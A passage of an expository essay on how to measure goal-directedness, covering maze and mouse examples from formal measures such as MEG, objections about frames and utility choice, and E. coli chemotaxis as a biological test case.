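(For following walls, the paper also prints a posterior figure of 17.24 where the gap is 25.46, so one of its numbers must be wrong. The device description is far ahead either way.)

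The triangle ran in circles for 25 steps. Guessing those steps at random would have scored 34.7, so the goal description did worse than random guessing. It is less clear whether the triangle wants to avoid walls, as an observer might say. Orseau and colleagues reply that "when there is a wall in front, turn right" describes the same behaviour without any wanting. That seems correct, but their list of goals did not include avoiding walls. The ratio of 110 billion to 1 is evidence against the triangle wanting a balloon, and a goal that mentioned walls would probably have scored much better.

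On the clumsy route, the triangle took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon, when 36 would have been enough. A goal can evidently help predict a system that pursues it badly. For 100 steps of random motion, blind guessing would have scored 138.6, better than both descriptions, yet the method gives the device description a probability of 92%. The two probabilities must add up to 1, so a description can get a high probability even when it predicts poorly.

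On another path, the triangle headed for one balloon, turned back before reaching it and went to the green one. The device description scored 64.49 and a single fixed goal scored 92.14 (lower is better), so one change of course was enough to make the triangle look like a device. When Orseau and colleagues let the goal change along the way, the score for goals dropped to 30.30. An observer who could change the goal freely at every step could fit any behavior, as in Shah's construction, but this method penalizes each change. A switch at step 20 adds ln 21 + ln 4, or about 4.4, to the score, so it lowers the total only if it improves the later predictions by more than that.

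### A reflex that plays Go

AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, contained a "policy network" that takes in a position and returns a move without searching ahead, so it is as much a reflex as turning at a wall. Orseau and colleagues argue that a goal may still be the best description of it. A mechanical description would consist mostly of a huge list of seemingly arbitrary weights, while "it wants to win at the game of go" takes one line. They judge descriptions by how concisely they predict the moves, so a system that never plans can count as an agent.

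The Go example is informal, with no calculation behind it. One line is enough only for someone who already has a way to find good Go moves. Describing the triangle by its goals has the same kind of advantage, because the description comes with a map of the maze and a route planner, while a device can react only to the next square.

Orseau and colleagues consider what would happen if the list of devices included every possible computer program, with more weight on shorter ones. One of those programs plans the best route to the red balloon and takes it. If that program took 1,000 bits to write down, describing an agent as a device would take at most about 1,000 bits more than describing it by its goal, however long the path.

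To restore the difference between agents and devices, Orseau and colleagues suggest also penalising programs for their running time, so that a device is penalised for the time it spends planning. But the agents' planning is still not penalised, so everything may now look like an agent. As a possible correction, they suggest doubling the penalty for each goal's length, but they didn't test this, and there is no particular reason to choose a factor of two. Dennett's chess player in the Game of Life raises the same difficulty, because attributing a goal to it mainly saves calculation. The value of that saving depends on how much calculation the observer can do, and Orseau and colleagues accept that their probabilities are relative to an observer.

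### A mouse that usually goes to the cheese

The odds in the maze grow with the length of the path, so they depend on how long we watch a system as well as how strongly it pursues a goal. The clumsy route produced better odds than the straight one, but nobody would call it more goal-directed. In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) instead measure how much a utility function improves the prediction of an average run through a task. They call this maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG.

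The main example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. The cheese is equally likely to be on the left or the right. The mouse sees where it is, then moves left or right. The utility function U gives 1 if the mouse gets the cheese and −1 if it doesn't. Suppose the mouse goes to the cheese 80% of the time.

To score U, an observer has to know what behaviour it predicts. If it predicted only perfect behaviour, a single wrong turn would refute it. MacDermott and colleagues therefore consider every average utility that the mouse could achieve, from the worst to the best. For each one, they take the policy that achieves it and is otherwise as random as possible. ("Entropy" is a measure of randomness, hence the name.) When there is only one decision to make, these policies all have the same form:

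probability of a move ∝ e^(β × expected utility of the move).

The number β stands for how rational the mouse is. At β = 0 it moves at random, and as β grows it makes the best move more and more reliably. A negative β describes a mouse that favours the worse move. The full definition, for a system with policy π, is

MEG_U(π) = max over π′ of E_π [ Σ ( log π′(move given what the system sees) − log(1 / number of possible moves) ) ].

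Here π′ ranges over the maximally random policies for U, the sum is over the system's decisions, and E_π is the average over the situations and moves that π produces. In words, an observer picks the π′ that best predicts the system, adds up the logarithms of the probabilities π′ gives to the system's moves, and subtracts the score for random guessing.

For the 80% mouse, the best π′ also goes to the cheese 80% of the time, which requires β = ln 2. Its average log probability is 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 = −0.50, while guessing between two moves gives ln(1/2) = −0.69. The mouse therefore scores 0.69 − 0.50 = 0.19 nats (a nat is the unit of information for natural logarithms, about 1.44 bits). This is little more than a quarter of the maximum, 0.69, which a mouse that always goes to the cheese scores. But the evidence accumulates over trials, and after 20 trials at 0.19 nats each, the odds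 are roughly 47 to 1 against a mouse that moves at random.

MEG does not depend on the units of utility, because β adjusts to compensate when U is rescaled. An older method would put U straight into the formula with β fixed at 1. For the mouse that never misses, the average log probability would then be −0.13, but doubling every number in U would raise it to −0.018. The mouse would seem more goal-directed only because the numbers in U were larger.

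MEG compares a goal only with blind guessing, not with a device description, so a wind-up toy that rolls towards cheese would score the same 0.69 as a hungry mouse. A high score shows that the goal helps predict behaviour, but the rule "move to the side where the cheese is" might predict it just as well. Orseau and colleagues did compare goals with device descriptions, but that comparison has the difficulty of choosing which goals and which devices to list.

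### A walk along a cliff

MacDermott and colleagues tried their measure in CliffWorld, a grid of 4 rows and 10 columns. The agent starts in the top left corner and has to reach the top right one without stepping on the cliff, which runs along the top row between them. At each step, wind has a 30% chance of carrying the agent one square further up than its move would take it. The agent gains 10 points in the goal square, loses 10 on the cliff and loses 1 anywhere else.

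One experiment mixed random moves into a good policy. When 10% of the moves were random, the policy scored 2.4 nats for the game's own reward. At 50% it scored 0.2, and at 70% or more it scored less than 0.01. The experiment also used a small neural network to search for the best-fitting utility function, and those scores fell too, from 26.1 to about 0.1.

Oddly, a policy that still headed for the goal 90% of the time scored only 2.4 on the game's own reward but 26.1 on a utility function produced by a neural network. The likely reason is MEG's assumption about mistakes. In the maximally random policies, mistakes are rarer when they lose more utility, whereas a random move is just as likely at the edge of the cliff as anywhere else. β has to be low to allow for the falls, and a low β predicts all the other moves badly. In Orseau's maze, mistakes are equally likely everywhere. Armstrong and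 Mindermann argued that nobody can infer a goal without assuming something about errors, and here the assumption may well change the score tenfold.

In the other experiment, MacDermott and colleagues made the goal easier to reach by widening it from one square to two, three and four, using an optimal policy each time. The scores for the game's own reward were 37.8, 21.4, 16.8 and 18.9. They fell as the task got easier, except for a small rise at four squares. When many different policies would do well, doing well is weaker evidence that a system is pursuing a goal.

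The utility functions found by the network kept scoring between 32 and 36, because the policy headed for the nearest goal squares whatever the width of the goal. It therefore fitted a narrower utility function, with points for those squares alone, better than it fitted the reward it was optimal for. (With a single goal square, the network found only 34.3 when the true reward gave 37.8. Its search can miss the best utility function, so its scores are lower bounds.)

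### Where the emptiness returns

Suppose the mouse always goes left, wherever the cheese is. It scores 0 with respect to the cheese, because it gets the cheese half the time and no β predicts its moves better than guessing. But if the utility function is defined on the mouse's own moves and gives 1 for going left, the mouse is perfectly predictable and scores the full 0.69. This is Shah's construction again. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that it works for every deterministic policy if the class of utility functions is rich enough. For the same reason, they say, measuring how goal-directed a language model is towards the text it writes would not be very informative.

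Their remedy is to let the utility function depend only on things like positions, and not on the system's actions. This doesn't help with three squares, because being on the left-hand square shows exactly which move the system made. It helps more in CliffWorld, where wind and alternative routes weaken the link between moves and positions. Orseau and colleagues mention another remedy, which is to penalise complicated utility functions.

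The score therefore depends largely on which variables the observer decides to count. If the observer leaves out the one that matters, such as a draught the mouse is following, the score will be low however single-mindedly the mouse follows it. MacDermott and colleagues therefore treat a low score as a lack of evidence for a goal, not as evidence that there is none. Measures that use a network's internals, such as the one in Xu and Rivera (2024), *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, might one day help observers choose the variables. Ideally, an observer could work out a trained system's candidate goals from its training, but *Math for AI safety* (2026) still describes a theory that could do this as an advance to hope for.

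MEG also doesn't distinguish pursuing a goal from avoiding it. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese scores 0.69 for U, the same as one that always runs to it, because β may be negative. MacDermott and colleagues defend this by saying that the score measures how unlikely it is that the result is an accident, and it is no accident that the mouse never gets the cheese. They add that anyone who dislikes this can put a minus sign in front of the score whenever the system does worse than random. That would separate the two mice, but it would not answer Armstrong and Mindermann's objection about the reversed sign, because it assumes that mice are competent.

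### The situations that nobody sampled

MEG averages over the situations a system encounters, so a small difference in policy can change the score a lot if it leads to different situations. Two mice might follow identical rules everywhere except at the first fork. One turns left into a corridor, where it makes ten perfect choices among four directions. The other turns right into an open room, where it wanders at random, as the first mouse would have done there. The first mouse scores about 14 nats and the second very little.

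Knowing what a system does in familiar situations, and even what it wants, may not be enough to predict what it will do in new ones. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) proves limits on such predictions for a system that acts on a model of the world. In one example, a medical AI chooses between treatments A and B. It knows exactly how both work in ordinary patients. A succeeds in 40% of them and B in 60%, so it prefers B. Then it has to treat people whose blood pressure another drug holds at a fixed value. With one set of beliefs about how blood pressure matters, the AI will expect A to succeed in 20% of these people and B in 80%, and will still choose B. With another set that fits the ordinary patients equally well, it will expect 80% for A and 40% for B, and will switch to A. Nobody can tell from its past decisions which beliefs it has.

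Bellot and colleagues also give the exact condition under which an observer can rule out at least one decision. Loosely, ruling one out is easier when the new situation resembles one that was already common. To learn more, the observer has to change the situation and watch what the system does.

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents as systems that would change their policy if their actions affected the world differently. Its example is also a mouse on three squares, but here the squares are icy. The mouse moves in the direction it chooses with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips the other way. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9, so choosing right gets the mouse the cheese 70% of the time and choosing left 30%. If somebody starts putting the cheese mostly on the left, a mouse that was after the cheese will start choosing left once it has had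 enough trials to discover the change.

Kenton and colleagues have two complaints about the approach of Orseau and colleagues. The first is that if a system makes only one choice between two options, the description of its behaviour is already too short for a goal to shorten it. This complaint might otherwise seem weaker than they suggest, but their mouse example addresses it, because the mouse's single left-or-right choice becomes informative once somebody moves the cheese. The second is that the approach considers only what a system actually does, so a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe could count as an agent trying to stop the water. Kenton and colleagues exclude the rock because it would do nothing different if the pipe were wider.

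A thermostat fails the test because it wouldn't adapt if somebody replaced the heater with a cooler. Its designers would have adapted, though, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat together with its design process as an agent. MacDermott and colleagues object that the experimenter has to label some variables as "mechanisms", such as the rule for where the cheese goes, and that the same mouse can come out as an agent or not depending on the labels. They also prefer a score to a yes-or-no answer. But they concede that MEG may not carry over to new situations, which they call its main drawback, and they suggest calculating it under interventions too.

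### No cheese, a stone and a second mouse

Rajcic and Søgaard aim most of their objections to behavioural measures at MEG. One objection is that in a maze without cheese, any mouse would count as seeking cheese. MacDermott and colleagues had already proved that a system scores 0 for any utility function its decisions cannot affect, which covers this case. If nothing the mouse does affects the utility, every policy has the same expected utility. The most random of these policies is blind guessing, which scores 0 by definition.

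Rajcic and Søgaard reply that 0 is then also the highest possible score, so all behaviours are still equally goal-directed towards the cheese. This is true, but it isn't a problem for the measure, because a score of 0 means that the maze provides no evidence either way. An experimenter can get evidence by putting the cheese back.

The theorem also covers the paper's example of a stone that wants cheese but cannot move, as the paper more or less accepts. If U depends only on ending up in a black hole, the theorem also covers a mouse that ends up in one whichever way it goes, because the proof needs only equal expected utilities. The paper suggests that the mouse might be an exception, because the answer could depend on whether the model treats the two routes as different outcomes, but the score is 0 either way. If U also depends on the route, the observer is testing a different goal.

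The theorem does not determine how finely to specify a goal. Rajcic and Søgaard ask how an observer could distinguish wanting to win a tennis match from wanting to win it by a certain margin, or wanting cheese from wanting the legal rights to it. The same problem arises in CliffWorld, where, with four goal squares, the narrow utility function scored 35.4 and the actual reward only 18.9. MacDermott and colleagues also prove that if a system's decisions affect a final outcome only through an intermediate one, the system must score at least as high for the intermediate outcome as for the final one. So a mouse that wants to eat cheese will score at least as high for standing where the cheese is as for eating it. An experimenter can separate many of these candidate goals by blocking the nearest goal squares, or by putting the mouse on a goal square with no cheese there, but each experiment separates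 only the goals that somebody thought to compare.

Their last example has two mice, each of which can smell the cheese and see what the other decides. Each decision depends on the other, so the causal diagram contains a loop, which MEG doesn't allow. If one mouse walks away from the cheese, the other has to work out whether it is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell. Game theory has methods for such cases, but they need assumptions about what each mouse knows, and the calculation grows exponentially with the number of decisions.

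An observer can sometimes remove the loop by letting each mouse react only to the other's previous move, and can then treat one mouse as part of the other's surroundings. The resulting score holds only for that particular companion. Competition causes another problem, which redrawing the diagram can't solve. A player who has mastered rock-paper-scissors scores 0, because the safest strategy is to choose each option a third of the time, and blind guessing gives the same prediction.

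### Whether goal-directedness can be objective

Rajcic and Søgaard deny that any such score is objective, and add that anyone who probes for intentional behaviour will find it. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, reach a similar position from reinforcement learning. They argue that an observer has to decide four things before measuring agency: where the system ends and its surroundings begin, which variables may count as causes, what makes a goal meaningful, and which changes in behaviour count as adapting. They argue philosophically, without a formal proof, that these choices are arbitrary. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) objects that agency would then be a property of a perspective rather than of the system.

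Something can depend on a frame of reference without being up to the observer. A train's speed depends on whether it is measured from the platform or from a passing car, but everyone on the platform gets the same answer. Likewise, anyone who uses Orseau's two lists and the straight path will get odds of about 940 to 1. Testing for a goal also doesn't always find one. The same lists favoured a device for the circles and the walls, and the mouse that always goes left scores 0 for cheese as a goal.

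The comparison with speed fails in one respect, which strengthens Rajcic and Søgaard's case. Physicists have a formula for converting a speed measured from the platform into one measured from the car, but no formula converts a mouse's score for cheese into its score for the left-hand square. The choice of variables can therefore change the verdict. Still, calling that choice "arbitrary" is too strong. Abel and colleagues themselves suggest that observers could choose frames by how well they predict, and a frame that still predicts the mouse's movements after the cheese has been moved is better than one that doesn't.

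Rajcic and Søgaard are open to using the measures as practical tools in suitable settings, provided that people state the assumptions. For AI systems, they would rather run realistic simulations and watch how behaviour changes under different constraints, without first defining a goal. But someone still has to decide which constraints to vary, and a suspected goal is a good guide. For example, someone who thinks the mouse is after the cheese will know to try moving the cheese.

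## Bacteria climbing a chemical gradient

The bacterium *Escherichia coli* swims towards some chemicals, called attractants, and away from others. Biologists understand the mechanism behind this behaviour, known as chemotaxis, better than the mechanism behind almost any other. An observer who thinks the cell may have a goal can therefore compare that explanation with a device description that covers nearly every part of the mechanism.

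### Runs, tumbles and a short memory

An *E. coli* cell has several thin filaments, or flagella, each with a motor at its base. When all the motors turn counterclockwise, the filaments form a bundle that pushes the cell forward in a fairly straight run, which lasts about a second on average. When one or more motors turn clockwise, their filaments leave the bundle and the cell tumbles for about a tenth of a second, then sets off in a roughly random direction. The cell cannot steer, so it can influence its path only by changing how soon it tumbles.

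A small difference in run length is enough to move a bacterium up a gradient. Suppose a cell in a narrow channel swims at 20 micrometres (thousandths of a millimetre) per second, and its runs last 1.1 seconds when it is heading up the gradient and 1 second when it is heading down. Half its runs go down the gradient, but on average it moves up at about 1 micrometre per second.

To lengthen the right runs, the cell has to detect whether it is moving up the gradient. It is too small to compare the concentrations at its two ends, so it compares the current concentration with that of the previous few seconds. *Multiple functions of flagellar motility and chemotaxis in bacterial physiology* (Colin, Ni and colleagues, 2021) describes the chain of reactions. Receptors in the cell's membrane bind the attractant, which makes an enzyme attached to them, CheA, less active. CheA adds phosphate to a small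 protein called CheY, which then diffuses to the motors and makes them turn clockwise. More attractant therefore means less active CheA, fewer tumbles and longer runs. Another enzyme keeps removing the phosphate, so the motors respond to CheA's current activity.

The memory comes from two slower enzymes, CheR and CheB, which add and remove methyl groups on the receptors. When CheA becomes more or less active than usual, they gradually return it to its usual activity. This process, called adaptation, takes roughly ten seconds. If the concentration rises and then stays high, the cell tumbles less for a while and then returns to its usual rate. The number of methyl groups lags behind the concentration, so it records recent concentrations.

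### The rule and the goal

The behaviour can be described as a rule, "tumble less often while the attractant is increasing", or as a goal, "get to where there is more attractant". The two descriptions are about equally short, and both predict that cells will drift up a gradient. The rule also predicts that the path will be crooked, with nearly half the runs leading away from the attractant. Someone who knew only the goal would expect the cell to turn round and swim straight there. They could add that the cell cannot steer and has poor senses, but that would mean describing a good part of the mechanism.

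The goal and the rule lead to different predictions when an experimenter changes the concentration without letting the cell move. For a cell stuck to a glass slide, a rise in attractant doesn't indicate which way to go, and longer runs would be of no use. The rule predicts that CheA will respond anyway. Researchers have tested this on hundreds of cells, and CheA responds just as it would if the cell were swimming up a gradient. The rule explains this without further assumptions, while an observer who attributes a goal to the cell has to add that it has been fooled, like the thermostat with a candle under its sensor.

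But a goal, unlike the rule, lets us calculate how well the best possible cell with the same limitations would do, and then measure how close a real cell comes.

### A speed limit set by information

Mattingly, Kamino and colleagues (2021), in *E. coli chemotaxis is information-limited*, made that calculation for shallow gradients. They took the goal to be climbing, and the limitation to be how much information about the changing concentration reaches the cell's swimming. One bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question with even odds. For a cell that runs and tumbles, they proved that

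v_d / v_0 ≤ F × √( ln 2 × I / (12 D) ).

Here v_d is the cell's drift speed up the gradient, v_0 is its swimming speed during a run, and I is the information in bits per second. D measures how quickly a running cell veers off course, and F is a number between 0 and 1 that depends on the cell's pattern of running and tumbling. For a typical *E. coli* cell, F is about 0.53. Because of the square root, quadrupling the information only doubles the limit.

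The limit allows a cell to climb at about 6% of its run speed with only a hundredth of a bit of information per second, although it would need about one bit per run to be sure whether it was going up or down. A hint that is right 56% of the time provides a hundredth of a bit. Such a hint is nearly useless for a single decision, but a cell makes a decision every second or so, and the small gains add up.

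Even if a cell ignored the attractant, its swimming would correlate with the concentration, because swimming up a gradient raises the concentration around it. Mattingly and colleagues wanted to measure only the information that came from the concentration's influence on the cell. They tracked freely swimming cells to learn what changes in concentration a cell encounters. Then they held other cells still, raised and lowered the attractant by 10% ten times each, and recorded CheA's response in 442 of them. They also recorded CheA's random fluctuations in 262 cells at a constant concentration.

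In the final experiment, cells swam in gradients of different steepness. In the steepest, the figures work out to about 0.035 bits per second reaching CheA and a drift speed of about 1.7 micrometres per second. Across the gradients, the cells climbed at about 66% of the highest speed their information allowed.

This result is better evidence than a proof that the cell's policy is optimal for some utility function, since every policy is optimal for some utility function. Mattingly and colleagues chose the goal beforehand, and the cells could have scored close to zero. But the 66% score doesn't measure how goal-directed a cell is, because a cell that picked up very little information and used all of it would score 100% while barely climbing the gradient.

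Noise inside the cell is the main reason the cells don't pick up more information. In 1977 the physicists Howard Berg and Edward Purcell pointed out that attractant molecules reach a cell at random moments, which limits how precisely even a perfect sensor could measure the concentration. They argued that bacteria come close to this physical limit, and biologists believed it for nearly fifty years. Mattingly, Kamino and colleagues (2025) tested the claim in *Chemotaxing E. coli do not count single molecules* and found that it was wrong. In shallow gradients, CheA's activity carries only about a hundredth of the information that the arriving molecules provide, and in the steepest gradient they considered, it carries about a tenth.

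Since speed depends on the square root of the information, an otherwise identical cell with an ideal sensor should climb about ten times faster in a shallow gradient and about three times faster in the steepest one. Simulations matched the square-root relation. Berg and Purcell had wrongly assumed that a cell must work out the direction of the gradient within a single run.

So the same bacterium is close to optimal or far from it, depending on where an observer sets the system's boundary. If the receptors and CheA are treated as a faulty instrument outside the system, the rest of the cell makes good use of the information it gets, but if they count as part of the system, the system is a poor climber. The two studies define information slightly differently, so their results can't just be multiplied. The boundary is one of the choices that Abel and colleagues said an observer must make before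 measuring agency. Here, at least, either choice is fine as long as the observer states it, because the two figures describe different systems and can both be true.

Mattingly and colleagues mention several reasons why *E. coli* may have a noisy sensor: it must work over a huge range of concentrations, detect many different chemicals, and not use too much energy. Any of these could be right. But unless someone measures these constraints separately, an observer who adds a new one to explain every shortfall will always find that the cell is optimal, which repeats Shah's construction.

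### Several answers to what the cell maximises

Using climbing speed as the utility function was an assumption. Clark and Grant's *The Bacterial Chemotactic Response Reflects a Compromise Between Transient and Steady State* considers two things a cell might need. In a large space, it should drift up the gradient soon after it arrives. In a small space that it has time to explore fully, it should end up spending most of its time where the attractant is concentrated. These two needs conflict, even though they sound alike.

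Let R(t) stand for how strongly the attractant that a cell met t seconds ago keeps it from tumbling now, and let τ be the length of an average run. Leaving out a constant, Clark and Grant show that

early drift = ∫ e^(−t/τ) R(t) dt,

final position = −∫ (t/τ + t²/2τ²) e^(−t/τ) R(t) dt.

Any interval where R is positive speeds the cells' initial drift up the gradient but worsens their final position. Suppose cells tumble less the more attractant they have recently met. Their runs up the gradient are longer than their runs down, so a group released together moves up at first. But when two of these cells pass each other at the same spot, the one heading down has just come from where there was more attractant, so it is less likely than the other to tumble and more likely to keep going in the same direction. Over time, this causes the cells to collect at the bottom of the gradient.

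Clark and Grant calculated the best response for each purpose and for a mixture of the two. Higher scores are better.

| Response designed for | Early drift | Final position |
|---|---|---|
| Early drift | 0.7 | −0.5 |
| Final position | −0.4 | 0.9 |
| A mixture | 0.5 | 0.05 |

The mixture has a short positive stretch followed by a longer negative one. The real response has the same shape. An earlier experiment measured it by giving cells a brief pulse of attractant and watching a single flagellum. The best fit gives the final position a weight of 0.56 relative to early drift.

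The weight of 0.56 may reflect what the sensor requires to work, in which case it gives no information about the relative importance of the two aims. Clark and Grant had expected a weight of 0.5 because the positive and negative stretches cancel at that value, so a constant concentration has no effect on tumbling, however high it is. A cell has to adapt like this to work over a wide range of concentrations.

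Other objectives fit as well. Colin and colleagues report that Antonio Celani and Massimo Vergassola found that *E. coli*'s response maximises the amount of nutrient a cell gets under the least favourable pattern of concentrations. This would suit a cell in unpredictable surroundings. In *Optimal sensing and control of run-and-tumble chemotaxis*, Nakamura and Kobayashi (2021) model the cell as maximising the distance it travels up the gradient, with earlier progress given more weight, minus a penalty for departing from a constant rate of tumbling. MacDermott and colleagues' measure makes a similar comparison with random behaviour. After adjusting three parameters, Nakamura and Kobayashi reproduce the measured speed at which CheR and CheB bring CheA back to normal.

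In Nakamura and Kobayashi's calculation, the cell also has something like a belief. Under the best strategy, it tracks the probability that it is heading down the gradient. The equations for this probability have the same form as the standard equations for receptor activity, so it is reasonable to say that the activity represents the probability. The match doesn't show that the objective is the right one, because an estimate of direction would be useful for almost any aim that involves climbing.

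At least three utility functions (the mixture, the worst case and the discounted distance) therefore each agree with some measurement of the normal cell. Choosing between them would mean finding surroundings in which maximising them requires different responses, and then seeing which response bacteria evolve there. Clark and Grant predict that mutants whose response is positive throughout will climb the gradient at first and then gather where there is least attractant. This can be tested, but the prediction follows from how the mutants' response affects their movements, so confirming it would not show what a normal cell maximises.

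Knowing the objective would not tell us the rule either. In *Optimal Chemotactic Responses in Stochastic Environments*, Godány, Khatri and Goldstein (2015) simulated bacteria in an environment where peaks of attractant grow and shrink, and scored them by how quickly they encountered a fixed amount of it. One strategy was *E. coli*'s. In another, called the speculator response, the cell tumbles more when the concentration is above its long-term average. Frequent tumbling keeps a cell roughly in place, so this one stays where conditions are good. When they get worse, it tumbles less and swims off to look elsewhere.

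*E. coli*'s strategy scored higher in most of these worlds because it was better at staying at a peak. The speculators left shrinking peaks sooner, and the two strategies scored almost the same where peaks were close together and changed slowly. The speculator response also closely fits the tumbling of the real bacterium *Rhodobacter sphaeroides* when it grows in air. An observer who knew only that a cell was seeking attractant could predict roughly where the cell would be, but not whether it would tumble more or less as the concentration rose.

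### Simulated cells that learn

Several recent studies use reinforcement learning, in which a program tries out actions and gradually learns to choose those that earn more reward or a smaller penalty. Whether these studies show that *E. coli*'s rule follows from a goal depends on what the programmer rewarded.

In Tovazzi, Muñoz-Gil and Caraglio (2025), *Run-and-Tumble Particles Learning Chemotaxis*, a simulated agent gets a reward only when it finds a round target. The agent is always either swimming or drifting. It can continue or switch, and every switch gives it a new random heading. At the start, about 0.6% of the agents found the target in the time allowed. Agents that could sense only their distance from the target reached about 20% after a million attempts and were still improving. Agents that could also sense whether they had just moved closer reached 94% after half a million attempts.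 These agents had learned to keep swimming for longer while getting closer and to stop sooner when they were not.

This is the rule *E. coli* follows, and the agent learned it without being programmed with it. The result shows that a reward for reaching the source is enough to produce the rule in an agent that can compare the present with the recent past. This makes it more plausible that natural selection produced the rule for the same reason. The result doesn't show that a bacterium learns the rule during its life, or that anything inside it corresponds to the reward. It also doesn't exclude other rewards, since an agent rewarded for every molecule it met might well have learned much the same rule.

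*Run-and-tumble chemotaxis using reinforcement learning* (Pramanik, Mishra and Chatterjee, 2025) penalizes its agent by 1 whenever it turns back when the attractant has been increasing or carries on when the attractant has been decreasing. The agent is thus penalized for breaking *E. coli*'s rule. It learns to gather near the peaks, but this can't explain why a cell should have that rule, because the penalties already contain it, much as Shah's utility function already contains the policy.

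*Autotaxis of a Run-and-Tumble Agent via Reinforcement Learning* (Pramanik, Mishra and Chatterjee, 2026), a later study by the same group, calculates the penalty for tumbling from the measured response of real *E. coli*. Its agent also releases attractant as it moves. The learning agent gathered at the peaks sooner and more closely than a simulated cell that followed the measured response without learning. This may help someone design a small robot. The study has the same limitation as the earlier one on the question of what bacteria seek, and the cell that the agent outperformed was also simulated.

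### Attractants that are not food

All the objectives so far have concerned attractant. But a bacterium needs food, and the obvious guess is that it climbs gradients to eat. Testing this requires an attractant that isn't food and a food that isn't an attractant.

The biochemist Julius Adler found both in 1969. *A Minimal Model of Metabolism-Based Chemotaxis* (Egbert, Barandiaran and Di Paolo, 2010) summarises his results and compares them with later work on *Azospirillum brasilense*, a bacterium that lives around plant roots and behaves in almost the opposite way to the species Adler studied.

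| Test | *E. coli* (Adler) | *A. brasilense* |
|---|---|---|
| Chemicals that the cell cannot metabolise | Some attract it | Close relatives of its attractants do not attract it |
| Chemicals that it metabolises well | Some do not attract it | The better the food, the stronger the attraction |
| An attractant when other food is present | Still attracts it | No longer attracts it |

The first two results for *E. coli* exclude a utility function that counts the nutrients a cell takes in, because the cell goes to places where it gains nothing and passes up places where it could feed. The cells that climbed efficiently in 2021 also gained no food by climbing, since the attractant was methyl-aspartate, a relative of the amino acid aspartate that *E. coli* can sense but not use as food. The third result excludes a function in which attractants matter only to a hungry cell.

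Adler had two further results. Attractants with similar structures interfere with one another, while unrelated ones do not. If a cell's utility were simply a sum, with so much for each molecule of one chemical and so much for each molecule of another, then an even background of one would not make a gradient of the other any less worth climbing. The interference therefore counts against a function of that kind, and it suggests that similar chemicals share a receptor. Adler also had mutants that no longer swam towards certain attractants but could still metabolise them. For these mutants the chemical is worth as much as ever, and only the means of detecting it has gone. (A vapour bubble, by contrast, has no detector to lose.)

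The only simple utility function that still fits Adler's *E. coli* is one that increases with the binding of particular receptors, which is little more than a restatement of the rule. Receptor binding is usually a fair proxy for food. Colin and colleagues cite several studies in which the strongest attractants of a given chemical type were also the ones that bacteria preferred to consume. The link can also be indirect. The soil bacterium *Bacillus subtilis* seems to follow amino acids because they lead to plant roots or decaying matter, not for the amino acids themselves.

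Treating food as the goal of *E. coli* therefore still helps explain why the species has the receptors it has, though not what an individual cell will do next. Someone guessing which of a hundred untested chemicals would attract *E. coli* would do better to start with good foods than to pick at random, but once Adler had tested a chemical, his result would be a much better guide.

*A. brasilense* looks like a stronger candidate for having a goal. When experimenters block the metabolism of one attractant, the cell stops swimming towards it but still swims towards the others. This resembles outcome devaluation, which psychologists use on rats, except that the bacterium doesn't have to remember the food's earlier value. The result excludes any utility function that depends only on concentrations or receptor binding, since neither has changed. The remaining option is a function of something like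 the energy the cell is producing.

Describing the cell as seeking energy replaces a long list of chemicals and predicts how the cell will respond to an untested one. But the rule "tumble less while energy production is increasing" is just as short and makes the same predictions. The goal is therefore better than a device description that lists chemicals, but no better than this one. Telling the goal and the rule apart would require making the cell's internal sensor register more energy when the cell was producing less. If the cell kept swimming towards starvation, that would show that it was following a proxy for energy here too, only one deeper inside the cell.

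Later experiments showed that Adler's conclusion was too general even for *E. coli*. He had found that glycerol, a good food, does not attract it, but another group found that it does at similar concentrations. *E. coli*'s movements towards the amino acid proline and towards succinate, another food, also seem to depend on metabolism, and it swims towards oxygen only if it can use it chemically. Because receptor binding does not explain all of these responses, a single utility function for *E. coli* needs at least two terms, one for binding and one for energy, and an observer has to decide how to weigh them. The device description also needs two parts, but these correspond to reactions that experimenters can switch off separately.

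To find out how little machinery a cell would need to follow its metabolism, Egbert and colleagues simulated one with no receptors. Its chance of tumbling rises with the amount of a substance that its metabolism produces, so it stays put while its metabolism is running well and swims off when it isn't. The simulation reproduces some of what experimenters have seen in *A. brasilense*. It shows that a cell can behave as if it were trying to keep itself going without any part that measures how well it is doing, though it cannot show that any real bacterium works this way. *E. coli* uses a similar strategy of tumbling in good places when experimenters disable its usual pathway.

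### The dispute over bacterial agency

Philosophers interpret these facts very differently. Pamela Lyon argues that bacteria have simple forms of perception, memory and valuation, and that these deserve to be called cognition. The methyl groups on the receptors are clearly a memory in one sense. But "it remembers the last few seconds" and "its methylation lags by a few seconds" lead to the same predictions, and the second description is more exact about how long the memory lasts.

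In *Natural Agency*, Fulda (2017) thinks that calling a bacterium either cognitive or a mere automaton is a false choice. He thinks bacteria adapt too well to be simple machines but are not open to reasons as thinkers are. He defines agency as an organism's capacity, at the level of its overall behaviour, to respond to affordances, which are the opportunities its surroundings offer. In an earlier abstract, *Bacteria Cognition and Natural Agency*, Fulda (2013) attributes the false choice partly to the assumption that anything with a goal must represent that goal and the means of reaching it.

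Fulda is right that a system can pursue a goal without representing it, as the simulated cell without receptors shows. But if the opportunity that *E. coli* responds to is a chance to feed, his account makes the wrong prediction about attractants that the cell cannot metabolise. If the opportunity is just more attractant, the account predicts correctly but adds nothing to the rule. Fulda could say that the cell responds to food and sometimes makes mistakes, but the only way to tell beforehand which chemicals will mislead it is to look at the receptors.

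His account does better at explaining the effects of damage. A capacity of the whole organism should sometimes survive the loss of one mechanism, and the fallback strategy of damaged *E. coli* fits this. It would be stronger evidence if cells still reached food after kinds of damage their ancestors could never have met, because an engineer could build a machine with a fallback strategy already in place.

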